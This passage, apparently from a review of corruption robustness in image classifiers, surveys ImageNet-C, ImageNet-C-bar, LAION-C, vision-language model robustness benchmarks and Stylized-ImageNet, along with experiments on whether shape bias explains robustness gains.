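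Their main method, adversarial noise training, replaces the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network. This generator learns to produce the noise that causes the most classification errors, within a fixed limit on its overall size, while the classifier learns to withstand it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the generator's current noise, and 20% gets noise from earlier stages so that the classifier can still withstand it. The researchers occasionally start a new generator from scratch to avoid getting stuck. In the simplest version, the generator treats each pixel separately. Another version allows clumps of up to three by three pixels, which look more like snow, and it improved the results on snow.

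The version with clumps has an mCE of about 64, calculated from group averages that Laugros and colleagues published, compared with about 77 for the standard ResNet-50. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so the improvement could come mainly from the noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues report equivalent results on the corruptions other than noise, and conclude that their method does not merely overfit to the noise types. In the figures from Laugros and colleagues, however, the network improved by 21 points on a group made up of noise, blur and pixelation, but by only 5 on the remaining types.

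### Distortions that resemble the test

Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a single type of operation each and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had seen. Those trained on geometric operations did much better than the baseline, while those trained on changes of colour did no better. This is probably because the training method overlaid several copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid. AugMix also blends shifted copies, and one of its largest gains was on motion blur, where it lowered the Corruption Error from 84 to 66.

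To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed pictures through a trained network and recorded the output of its last hidden layer, \(\hat{f}\), before and after applying a transformation \(t\). The average change gives the transformation a position in a space of features:

\[
f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]
\]

Next they drew a large sample \(A\) of the transformations that a training method produces, and measured how close the nearest one comes to the average position of a test corruption \(c\):

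\[
d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert
\]

They used the nearest transformation instead of the average one because networks memorize rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of pictures with impulse noise and pictures with motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had that noise.

The researchers then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. Networks trained on transformations closer to a test corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, but weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. A further experiment is more convincing because it varied the similarity directly. The researchers generated 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by their distance from the test corruptions, and trained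 networks on small selections. Training on about 100 of the most similar transformations gave an error roughly one percentage point lower than training on AugMix's usual random ones, while training on the least similar gave an error about five points higher. The photographs and the basic operations were the same each time, so the difference must come from how closely the training transformations resembled the test corruptions.

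### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten types each, all about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with standard training. They kept the ten types that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C and called the result ImageNet-C-bar. The ten include a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture, bright sparkles, and waves in concentric circles. They fixed the procedure before they looked at how any training method performed.

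The next table compares average errors for ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's error. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square region of each picture, and DeepAugment distorts a picture's representation inside another network.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
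| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its benefit on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth of its gain there, while AugMix kept three-fifths. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain these losses, because five networks whose robustness came mainly from more data or a better design showed no consistent decline, and three of them did better on the new benchmark.

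Even these figures depend on which corruptions are in the set. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the standard network's 57.4%. AugMix would still have a lower error, at 54.3%. Mintun and colleagues compare the 15 corruption types to a very small test set, and recommend that researchers keep a set of dissimilar corruptions that they do not use for tuning.

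The lost benefit is good evidence that the networks had practised on similar corruptions, but it does not rule out that they also stopped relying on a cue. A network that relies less on fine texture should do better only when a corruption damages texture, and fewer of the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar do. Mintun and colleagues suggest this may be why training on stylised images lost most of its advantage, even though stylised images look nothing like the corruptions in either benchmark.

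### Measuring the overlap between corruptions

Laugros and colleagues approached the problem from the side of the benchmark. Their overlapping score measures how far practice on one corruption helps with another. They train three copies of a network, one on clean images only and the others with corruption 1 or corruption 2 added to half of the images. For each copy \(m\), the robustness \(R_c^m\) is its accuracy under corruption \(c\) divided by its accuracy on clean images. The score is

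\[
O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}
\]

where "std" stands for the copy trained on clean images. Suppose that this copy has a robustness of 0.5 on both corruptions, that each specialist reaches 0.9 on its own corruption, and that it reaches 0.7 on the other's. Both fractions are then 0.2/0.4, and the overlap is 0.5. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions that do not help with each other at all score 0.

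Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes, and got very similar results from two network designs. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. All of these damage texture, so they would be expected to overlap if training on any of them taught a network to rely less on texture. ImageNet-C therefore gives extra weight to texture damage in general, not only to noise. The researchers put the eight corruptions with the most overlap in one group and the other seven in another. AugMix had lowered ResNet-50's Corruption Error by 15 points on the overlapping group but by 8 on the rest, and DeepAugment had lowered it by 22 and 10.

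They also found two simple corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15. One paints a plain border around the picture, and the other covers part of it with a plain square. A person would hardly notice either. The standard ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 53 on the border and 63 on the square. The network trained with adversarial noise did worse, at 58 and 71, and so did DeepAugment, at 60 and 72, even though both have much better ImageNet-C scores. AugMix was slightly better than the standard network on the border and no different on the square. Perhaps a network that no longer uses fine detail has less information left when part of the object is hidden, but they didn't test that explanation.

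### What does carry over

Some of the improvement does carry over to corruptions outside ImageNet-C. All seven training methods that Mintun and colleagues compared still beat standard training on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix reduced the error from 57.7% to 52.4%, and combining it with DeepAugment reduced the error to 48.3%. The methods with the widest range of distortions generally kept more of their gains, which suggests that more varied training distortions are more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption.

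Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results were very different from those of the 2018 experiment. For each corruption in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, they trained a network on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. It rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast. The gain on impulse noise is easy to explain because other kinds of noise remained in the training set, but the gain on contrast is harder to attribute to a similar corruption in training. Accuracy on fog hardly improved, and accuracy on brightness fell slightly.

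However, none of these methods trains a network to stop using the background, because the distorted training images, like the corrupted test images, still show the cow in its pasture.

### Robust pathways inside a network

The experiments described so far date from 2018 to 2023, and most used convolutional networks that are now old. More recently, in *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the inside of the network instead of the training images. They call the computation that leads from the image to a single unit a pathway, and they consider a pathway robust if corrupting the image changes the unit's output only a little relative to the change in the image. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust pathways was high in the early layers and fell steadily towards the later ones.

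To test whether robust pathways affect the network's final answer, they divided the units in its first stage into a more stable half and a less stable half. They switched off one half at a time, retrained only a final classification layer on clean images, and measured how much accuracy the network lost under corruption. The network lost less accuracy when they left the more stable half on.

Their training method uses this by comparing, early in training, how the first-stage units respond to clean and corrupted versions of the same images, and keeping the more stable half. It replaces the other half with altered copies of the kept filters, such as flipped or transposed ones, and normal training then continues. For ResNet-50, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 72.4, while accuracy on clean images dropped by 1.2 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, the mCE fell only from 79.4 to 78.2. Adding the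 method to AugMix improved the score on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but slightly worsened it on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4.

The same difference appears in their main ImageNet comparison. The method improved the ImageNet-C score in all 11 combinations of network and training, by an average of 3.7 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, the average gain was 1.1 points, and four of the 11 got slightly worse. The problem that Mintun and colleagues described in 2021 therefore persists, though not in every case. ConvNeXt-base, the most accurate network in the comparison, gained about 3 points on both benchmarks.

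In this study, "robust" means stable under corruption, whether or not the feature belongs to the object's class. A unit that responds to pasture could easily count as robust, so keeping the stable pathways could preserve or even strengthen a network's reliance on the background.

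## LAION-C and distortions rare on the web

ImageNet-C tests how well a network handles unfamiliar damage only if the network was not trained on damaged pictures. This was a fair assumption in 2018, because most networks were trained on ImageNet's largely clean photographs, but it no longer holds for web-trained models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it generalises to new kinds of damage, or because it was trained on the kinds in the test.

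Models still make mistakes on ImageNet-C, but recent models' scores are close together, which Li and colleagues describe as saturation. Li and colleagues compared nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, a version of LAION with about two billion images. The models' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, the benchmark meant to replace ImageNet-C, and about 10 points on average on other common out-of-distribution tests. Some of those tests use drawings or other unusual styles, which earlier researchers had also found in web collections.

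### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation photographs. Li and colleagues designed the distortions to be rare even on the web. Mosaic divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour. Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs at random positions. Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures. Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels. Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short strokes, each with the average colour of the area it replaces and a slant that follows nearby edges. Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid.

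Unlike any corruption in ImageNet-C, Mosaic and Stickers add pieces of other objects. For a network that relies on local detail, these pieces can be strong evidence for the wrong class. But neither the six LAION-C distortions nor the ImageNet-C corruptions put the object in a different setting.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, boat, chair and tool, with 273 photographs of each. Applying six distortions at five strengths produced 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models and 19 students. Each student sorted 600 pictures in a darkened booth, giving 11,400 judgements. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, after which the student had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students earned a bonus for high accuracy, and they practised on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones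 in the test.

### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is the search of LAION, but they do not report searching it for pictures that resemble their own distortions. They took the idea for the Glitched distortion from a public program that makes such images, so similar pictures probably exist on the web.

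Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C reduced to the same 16 classes, which Li and colleagues also take as evidence that LAION-C is probably further from the training data. However, a familiar distortion can still be hard if it hides most of the object. At the strongest setting, Stickers hides about 92% of the object and Geometric Shapes about 93%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet got 19.9% right on LAION-C, with 16 classes to choose from, while the ResNet-50 of 2018 got about 39% right on ImageNet-C, with 1,000 classes. Neither network had trained on web images, so LAION-C seems to be harder even when both kinds of distortion are new to the network.

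The most direct evidence comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are. A network converts every image into a list of numbers, called features, and the FID compares the averages \(\mu\) and the covariances \(\Sigma\) of these features in the two collections:

\[
\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)
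\]

Measured with features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that LAION-C is less like LAION on average than ImageNet-C is, but the average may not matter, since networks can memorise rare examples. A few thousand mosaics among two billion pictures would hardly change the average but might be enough for a model to learn from.

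ImageNet-C still has some value for ranking models. Among 40 models that got at least 60% right on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means the two benchmarks agree on which model is better for about 83% of pairs.

### People and models on the same pictures

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 systems for which Li and colleagues list full results. The last two columns give the scores of ViT-H, a large vision transformer, before and after extra training on the distortions.

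| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

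People still have a slight edge on Mosaic, and the best person and the best model are level on Glitched. The best model is slightly ahead on Vertical Lines overall, but the best person beats every model at the strongest setting. The best model leads by 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions. People were still ahead in the 2018 experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues.

Comparing the best model with the best person is a little unfair to people. Each student saw at most two of the six distortions, so on average only about six people saw each one, and a larger group would probably have included someone better. Comparing models with the average person avoids this problem, and EVA02-L, a vision transformer, beat the average person on all six distortions.

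Li and colleagues also tested two vision-language models on 48,000 of the images. GPT-4o got 54.1% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 50.2%, both between the average human score (47.0%) and the best (55.2%). Newer models have since replaced both of these 2024 systems.

### Training on the distortions themselves

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distorted pictures no longer contain enough information to identify the object. To check, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions added. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 19.4% to 90.0% on the strongest level of Vertical Lines, while its accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The distorted pictures therefore did contain enough information, but the model had not been able to use it before the extra training.

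The size of the gain is uncertain for two distortions because the paper's appendix doesn't match its main results. Averaged across distortion strengths, the appendix figures rise from 45.4% to 61.0% for Stickers and from 12.3% to 90.2% for Geometric Shapes. The main results also show a large improvement for both.

Li and colleagues remark that the retrained model probably does so well by using "un-human-like (or 'spurious') features". They did not test this, and they ran the experiment only to measure how much usable information was left. If they are right, the experiment shows only that the picture as a whole still indicates the class, and the object alone might not. For example, when stickers hide nine-tenths of a boat, the water still visible may be better evidence of the class than the visible parts of the hull.

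### Different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide beyond what chance would produce:

\[
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)
\]

Here \(a_1\) and \(a_2\) are the two accuracies, \(p_o\) is the share of pictures on which the observers are both right or both wrong, and \(p_e\) is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each get 70% right. By chance they would both be right on 49% of the pictures and both wrong on 9%, so \(p_e\) is 0.58. If they agree on 75%, \(\kappa\) is 0.17/0.42, or about 0.4. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

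Li and colleagues report values from 0 to 0.4 between models and people, though the caption of their plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. Earlier researchers had found a similar range for older models. A model that used the same information as people should tend to fail on the same pictures. The low values therefore suggest that the newer models became more accurate without becoming more like people, and that they rely on different information.

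This argument needs caution for two reasons. First, \(\kappa\) cannot reach 1 when one observer is much more accurate than the other. EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score, got 67.5% right and the average person got 47.0%. Even if EVA-G had been right on every picture that people got right, \(\kappa\) would have been only about 0.6. Second, people also differ from one another, and only one person classified each picture, so we cannot tell from the data how well two people would have agreed. The models' mistakes do differ from people's, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how unusual the difference is.

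### Which cues the best models use

Li and colleagues think the best models use many cues, "including, in all likelihood, background pixels", and conclude that these models no longer depend on one strategy that fails when a distortion removes a particular cue. Their main evidence comes from Stickers, where some models classify pictures correctly when almost nothing of the object is visible. These models have presumably used what is left of the background.

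The LAION-C paper measured accuracy, the share of the object hidden and error consistency, but it inferred that models use the background. It did not remove or replace any backgrounds, and it acknowledges that finding out which cues the models rely on would take further work. Experiments that change the background directly are a better test of whether models use it.

Another possible explanation they mention is that the EVA models learned partly by masked image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. This gives the network practice at coping with covered objects. The published figures are not much help in judging this idea. BEiTv2-L, which also learned this way, got 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, although both distortions cover the object. The appendix has almost the same odd split for ViT-H, which suggests an error in the figures for these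 two distortions.

Not all models seem to use the background. When GPT-4o misclassified a Stickers image, it typically named something on one of the stickers and ignored the background. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake.

If the inference is right for the strongest classifiers, it is a reason not to treat a good corruption score as a sign that a network is free of spurious cues. Stickers land all over the picture, so they damage the background about as much as the object, and in the two-cue example the rule with the spurious cue stayed ahead under that kind of damage. Li and colleagues suggest that better performance, which once indicated progress towards human-like recognition, now indicates a less human-like model.

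### Questions about damaged pictures

Researchers have also begun to test vision-language models with questions about corrupted images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It used 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. Of the multiple-choice questions, 869 came from MMBench, which depends heavily on seeing the picture, and 532 came from MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

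They also asked every question without its picture. Average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B got 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions right with the pictures and 24.4% without them, while guessing among ten options would give 10%. The wording of a question and its options is therefore also a cue, and corrupting the picture does not remove it.

The harm depended heavily on the type of corruption. On MMBench, the strongest JPEG compression lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Enlarging the picture by a factor of six lowered every model's score by between 26 and 34 points. The strongest elastic transformation lowered scores by 23 to 29 points, and even mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1 on average. The JPEG result is to be expected of models trained on web images, which are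 often compressed. But elastic transformation and frosted-glass blur are both ImageNet-C types, so some of that benchmark's corruptions are still hard. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these changes are harmful because they disturb the small patches into which vision transformers divide an image, whereas compression and changes of light leave the layout intact. They did not test this explanation.

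They also emphasise that damage that looks severe to a person is often not what hurts a model most. The harm from frosted-glass blur even fell as the blur got stronger, from 7.0 points to 4.1 for the Qwen models. This may be partly a fault in the scale, because the published settings change only the amount of smoothing, and more smoothing could hide some of the scrambled pixels.

Some of the 133 settings can change the correct answer, so they are not strictly corruptions. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right, and inverting its colours turns black into white, but Saxena and colleagues kept the expected answers the same. The average losses on MMBench of 6.9 points for mirroring and 10.1 for inverted colours may therefore include some answers that were right for the altered picture but marked wrong.

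They also calculated an mCE, using Gemma-3-12B as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest mCE on MMBench, at 62.9. But it also made only 63% as many mistakes as Gemma on clean pictures (9.3% error against 14.7%), so most of its better score comes from better general accuracy, as with the early ImageNet-C results.

Neither more reasoning nor more parameters reliably helped. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering still lost about 30 points on MMBench in the worst setting. In a much smaller test, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) blurred 100 pictures that two models had handled correctly. The compressed 7-billion-parameter model and the 0.5-billion-parameter model each lost three points, though 100 pictures are too few to reveal a modest difference between them.

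*DistortBench* (2026) tests a separate ability, naming the distortion. The best of 18 models identified 61.9% of distortions, and GPT-5.4 identified 51.6%. A majority vote of people reached 65.7%, but this was based on only 233 samples.

### Right answers with weaker support

A vision-language model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest probability, so it can miss changes in the rest of the distribution. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built BENCH-C to measure these changes. From 4,000 questions, they selected 849 that covered varied content and on which three small models changed their answers as corruption increased. They applied 19 corruptions at five strengths, which gave 80,655 image-question pairs, and tested 13 models.

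For each answer they calculate the gap between confidence and correctness:

\[
C = \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is right}] - p_{\max}\big|
\]

The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and \(p_{\max}\) is the probability of the option the model chose. A confident right answer has a small gap and a confident wrong one a large gap. They also measure how evenly the probability is spread over the options, with an entropy \(S\) between 0 and 1. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines the changes in both from the clean to the corrupted picture:

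\[
\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+
\]

Here \([x]_+\) is \(x\) if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalises a model that becomes more certain while its gap grows, and the last term reduces the credit for an improvement that comes with more uncertainty. A negative score means the answers have become less reliable.

In an invented example with two questions, accuracy rises while reliability falls. On a clean picture, a model gives the right option of question A a probability of 0.90. On question B, it gives a wrong option 0.40 and the right one 0.38. After mild blur, the right option of A drops to 0.55 and the two leading options of B swap probabilities, so the model now gets both questions right instead of one. But the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.45 on A and from 0.40 to 0.60 on B, so the RAS is negative for both. Question B also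 shows that the measure oddly treats a right answer with a probability below one half as less reliable than a wrong answer with the same probability.

Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while degrading the distribution over answers, but they do not say how often this happens or how large the gains are. Averaged over all corruptions and strengths, accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the average gains from mild corruption were below half a point, and Saxena and colleagues treat them as possibly random variation. The effect is therefore better seen as possible in particular settings than as a general benefit of blur or noise.

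There is firmer evidence that corruption can make answers either worse or better. It made 23% of the originally right answers wrong and 10% of the originally wrong answers right. For 11 of the 13 models, the average RAS was negative for questions the model originally got right and positive for those it got wrong in more than three-quarters of the combinations of corruption and strength. Answers that stayed right lost little support, with an average RAS of −0.019. All these effects are probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which models waver.

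A model that switches between options at random will sometimes land on the right one, so doing better on a damaged picture doesn't necessarily mean that the damage hid a misleading cue. Sui and colleagues favour an explanation like random switching, because stronger corruption improved the originally wrong answers more but harmed the originally right ones by an even greater amount.

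## Stylized-ImageNet and the test of reliance on texture

In the LAION-C experiments, researchers counted how many distorted pictures a model classified correctly and could only infer which cues it had used. For texture, researchers have tried to measure a model's reliance on the cue directly. Many ImageNet-C corruptions damage texture more than outline, so if the 2018 claim holds for any inessential cue, a network that stops relying on texture should do better on corrupted photographs.

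### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" (71.1% probability) and a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" (81.4%). It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" (63.9%), and none of its three most probable answers was a cat.

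The researchers made these cue-conflict pictures by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. They started with 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, all from 16 everyday categories. The textures were patches of skin or fur for animals and usually many copies of the same object, such as bottles side by side, for man-made objects. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks in the test could classify before they were combined. This gave 1,280 pictures, but they excluded 80 from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

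Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked them to choose the category they saw and did not mention shape or texture. The researchers summarised the answers of people and networks as a shape bias:

\[
\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}
\]

Here \(N_{\text{shape}}\) is the number of answers that match the picture's shape and \(N_{\text{texture}}\) is the number that match its texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These designs date from 2012 to 2015, and the result became the standard evidence that networks of that generation recognise objects by their texture.

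The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 10 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 80 others has a shape bias of 50%, although it failed on most of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of their pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The four scores cast some doubt on a simple link between shape bias and robustness. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks, but its mCE of 100 is worse than ResNet-50's 76.7. The two networks differ in many other ways, so a fair test has to change the shape bias of a single architecture.

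### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur may turn into brushstrokes or blocks of colour. Because the choice of painting does not depend on the class, texture no longer predicts the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict pictures, so that a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one method.

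BagNets can test whether the repainting in Stylized-ImageNet removed the texture cue, because they only combine evidence from small patches and cannot use the arrangement of parts across the picture. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained and tested on the stylised pictures reached 79.0%, so enough information about shape remained to recognise most objects.

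Training on stylised pictures alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved results on 13 of the 15 corruption types. Geirhos and colleagues had not trained on any of those corruptions, and they credited the improvement to a shape-based representation, which stays fairly stable when noise or snow disturbs the texture. This seemed to confirm the 2018 claim, since making an inessential cue useless in training had improved the ImageNet-C score.

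However, the shape bias of 81% and the mCE of 69.3 belong to different networks. The next table covers all four versions of ResNet-50. Its last column shows accuracy on corrupted pictures as a share of accuracy on clean ones, using accuracies that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured on ImageNet-C and its four extra corruptions in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures | mCE | Share of accuracy kept under corruption |
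|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 54% |
| Stylised only | 60.2% | 77.3 | 66% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 63% |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.7% | 73.8 | 57% |

The network trained only on stylised pictures had a much higher shape bias than the standard one but was no more robust as measured by mCE. However, it was also 16 points less accurate on clean photographs, and it kept the largest share of its accuracy when they were corrupted. Critics and defenders of the shape explanation can therefore both cite this network, depending on which measure they use.

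Stylisation makes texture useless as a cue, but it also shows the network a wide variety of unusual images, much as AugMix and other augmentations do. That variety could have improved the score whether or not the network came to rely more on shape.

### Edge maps and stylised edges

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by raising shape bias another way. They turned each photograph into an edge map, a black-and-white drawing of its contours. This keeps the object's shape and removes its texture, but adds none of the variety of the paintings. Training on edge maps should help if reliance on shape makes a network robust, but should help little if variety is the cause. In that case, stylisation should help even when the texture remains.

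To weaken the texture cue further, they altered the network's internal signals while it trained on ordinary photographs. Research on style transfer has shown that the mean \(\mu\) and standard deviation \(\sigma\) of a feature map, the grid of outputs from one filter, capture much of a picture's style. Mummadi and colleagues replaced both with random values:

\[
X' = m + s \cdot \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma}
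\]

Here \(X\) is the original feature map, \(X'\) is the altered one, and \(s\) and \(m\) are random numbers, with \(s\) between 0.1 and 1 and \(m\) between −1 and 1. The map keeps its pattern, so the network can still find the contours, but the style changes every time.

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the baseline trained first on altered pictures and then on a mixture of altered pictures and photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so unequal accuracy doesn't complicate the comparison. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network classified by shape and by texture, the shape bias calculated from those counts, and the average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

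| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

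Training on edge maps raised the shape bias from 22% to 75% but lowered accuracy under corruption by almost three points. The edge-map network did better than the baseline on speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%) and worse on frost (61.0% against 66.6%) and pixelation (70.9% against 78.5%). The networks trained with stylisation were 6.9 to 14.3 points more accurate than the baseline.

Each blended picture is an equal mix of a photograph and a stylised edge map, so it keeps some of the original texture. The network trained on these pictures had the lowest shape bias of the five altered networks but the highest accuracy under corruption. The researchers concluded that stylisation works as strong augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

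One of their supporting claims depends on how shape bias is measured. They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs because it gave 46 shape answers and the other gave 34. By the ratio that Geirhos and colleagues used, the edge-map network is less shape-biased, at 75% compared with 94%. A second test supports their description, since cutting pictures into a four-by-four grid and shuffling the pieces harmed the edge-map network's performance more. The edge-map network is far more shape-biased than the baseline by either measure, so the main result does not depend on which one is used.

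The pattern also held for other network architectures. With ResNet-50, accuracy under corruption was 58.0% after training on photographs, 52.2% with edge maps and 78.2% with stylised photographs. The three training sets ranked in the same order for DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Taking styles from other photographs in the training set worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

These experiments show that a higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, but they leave open whether relying on shape can help. An edge map consists of thin lines, and a network that learns to rely on them may perform poorly when noise adds false lines or blur removes real ones. A network that used broader aspects of shape might do better.

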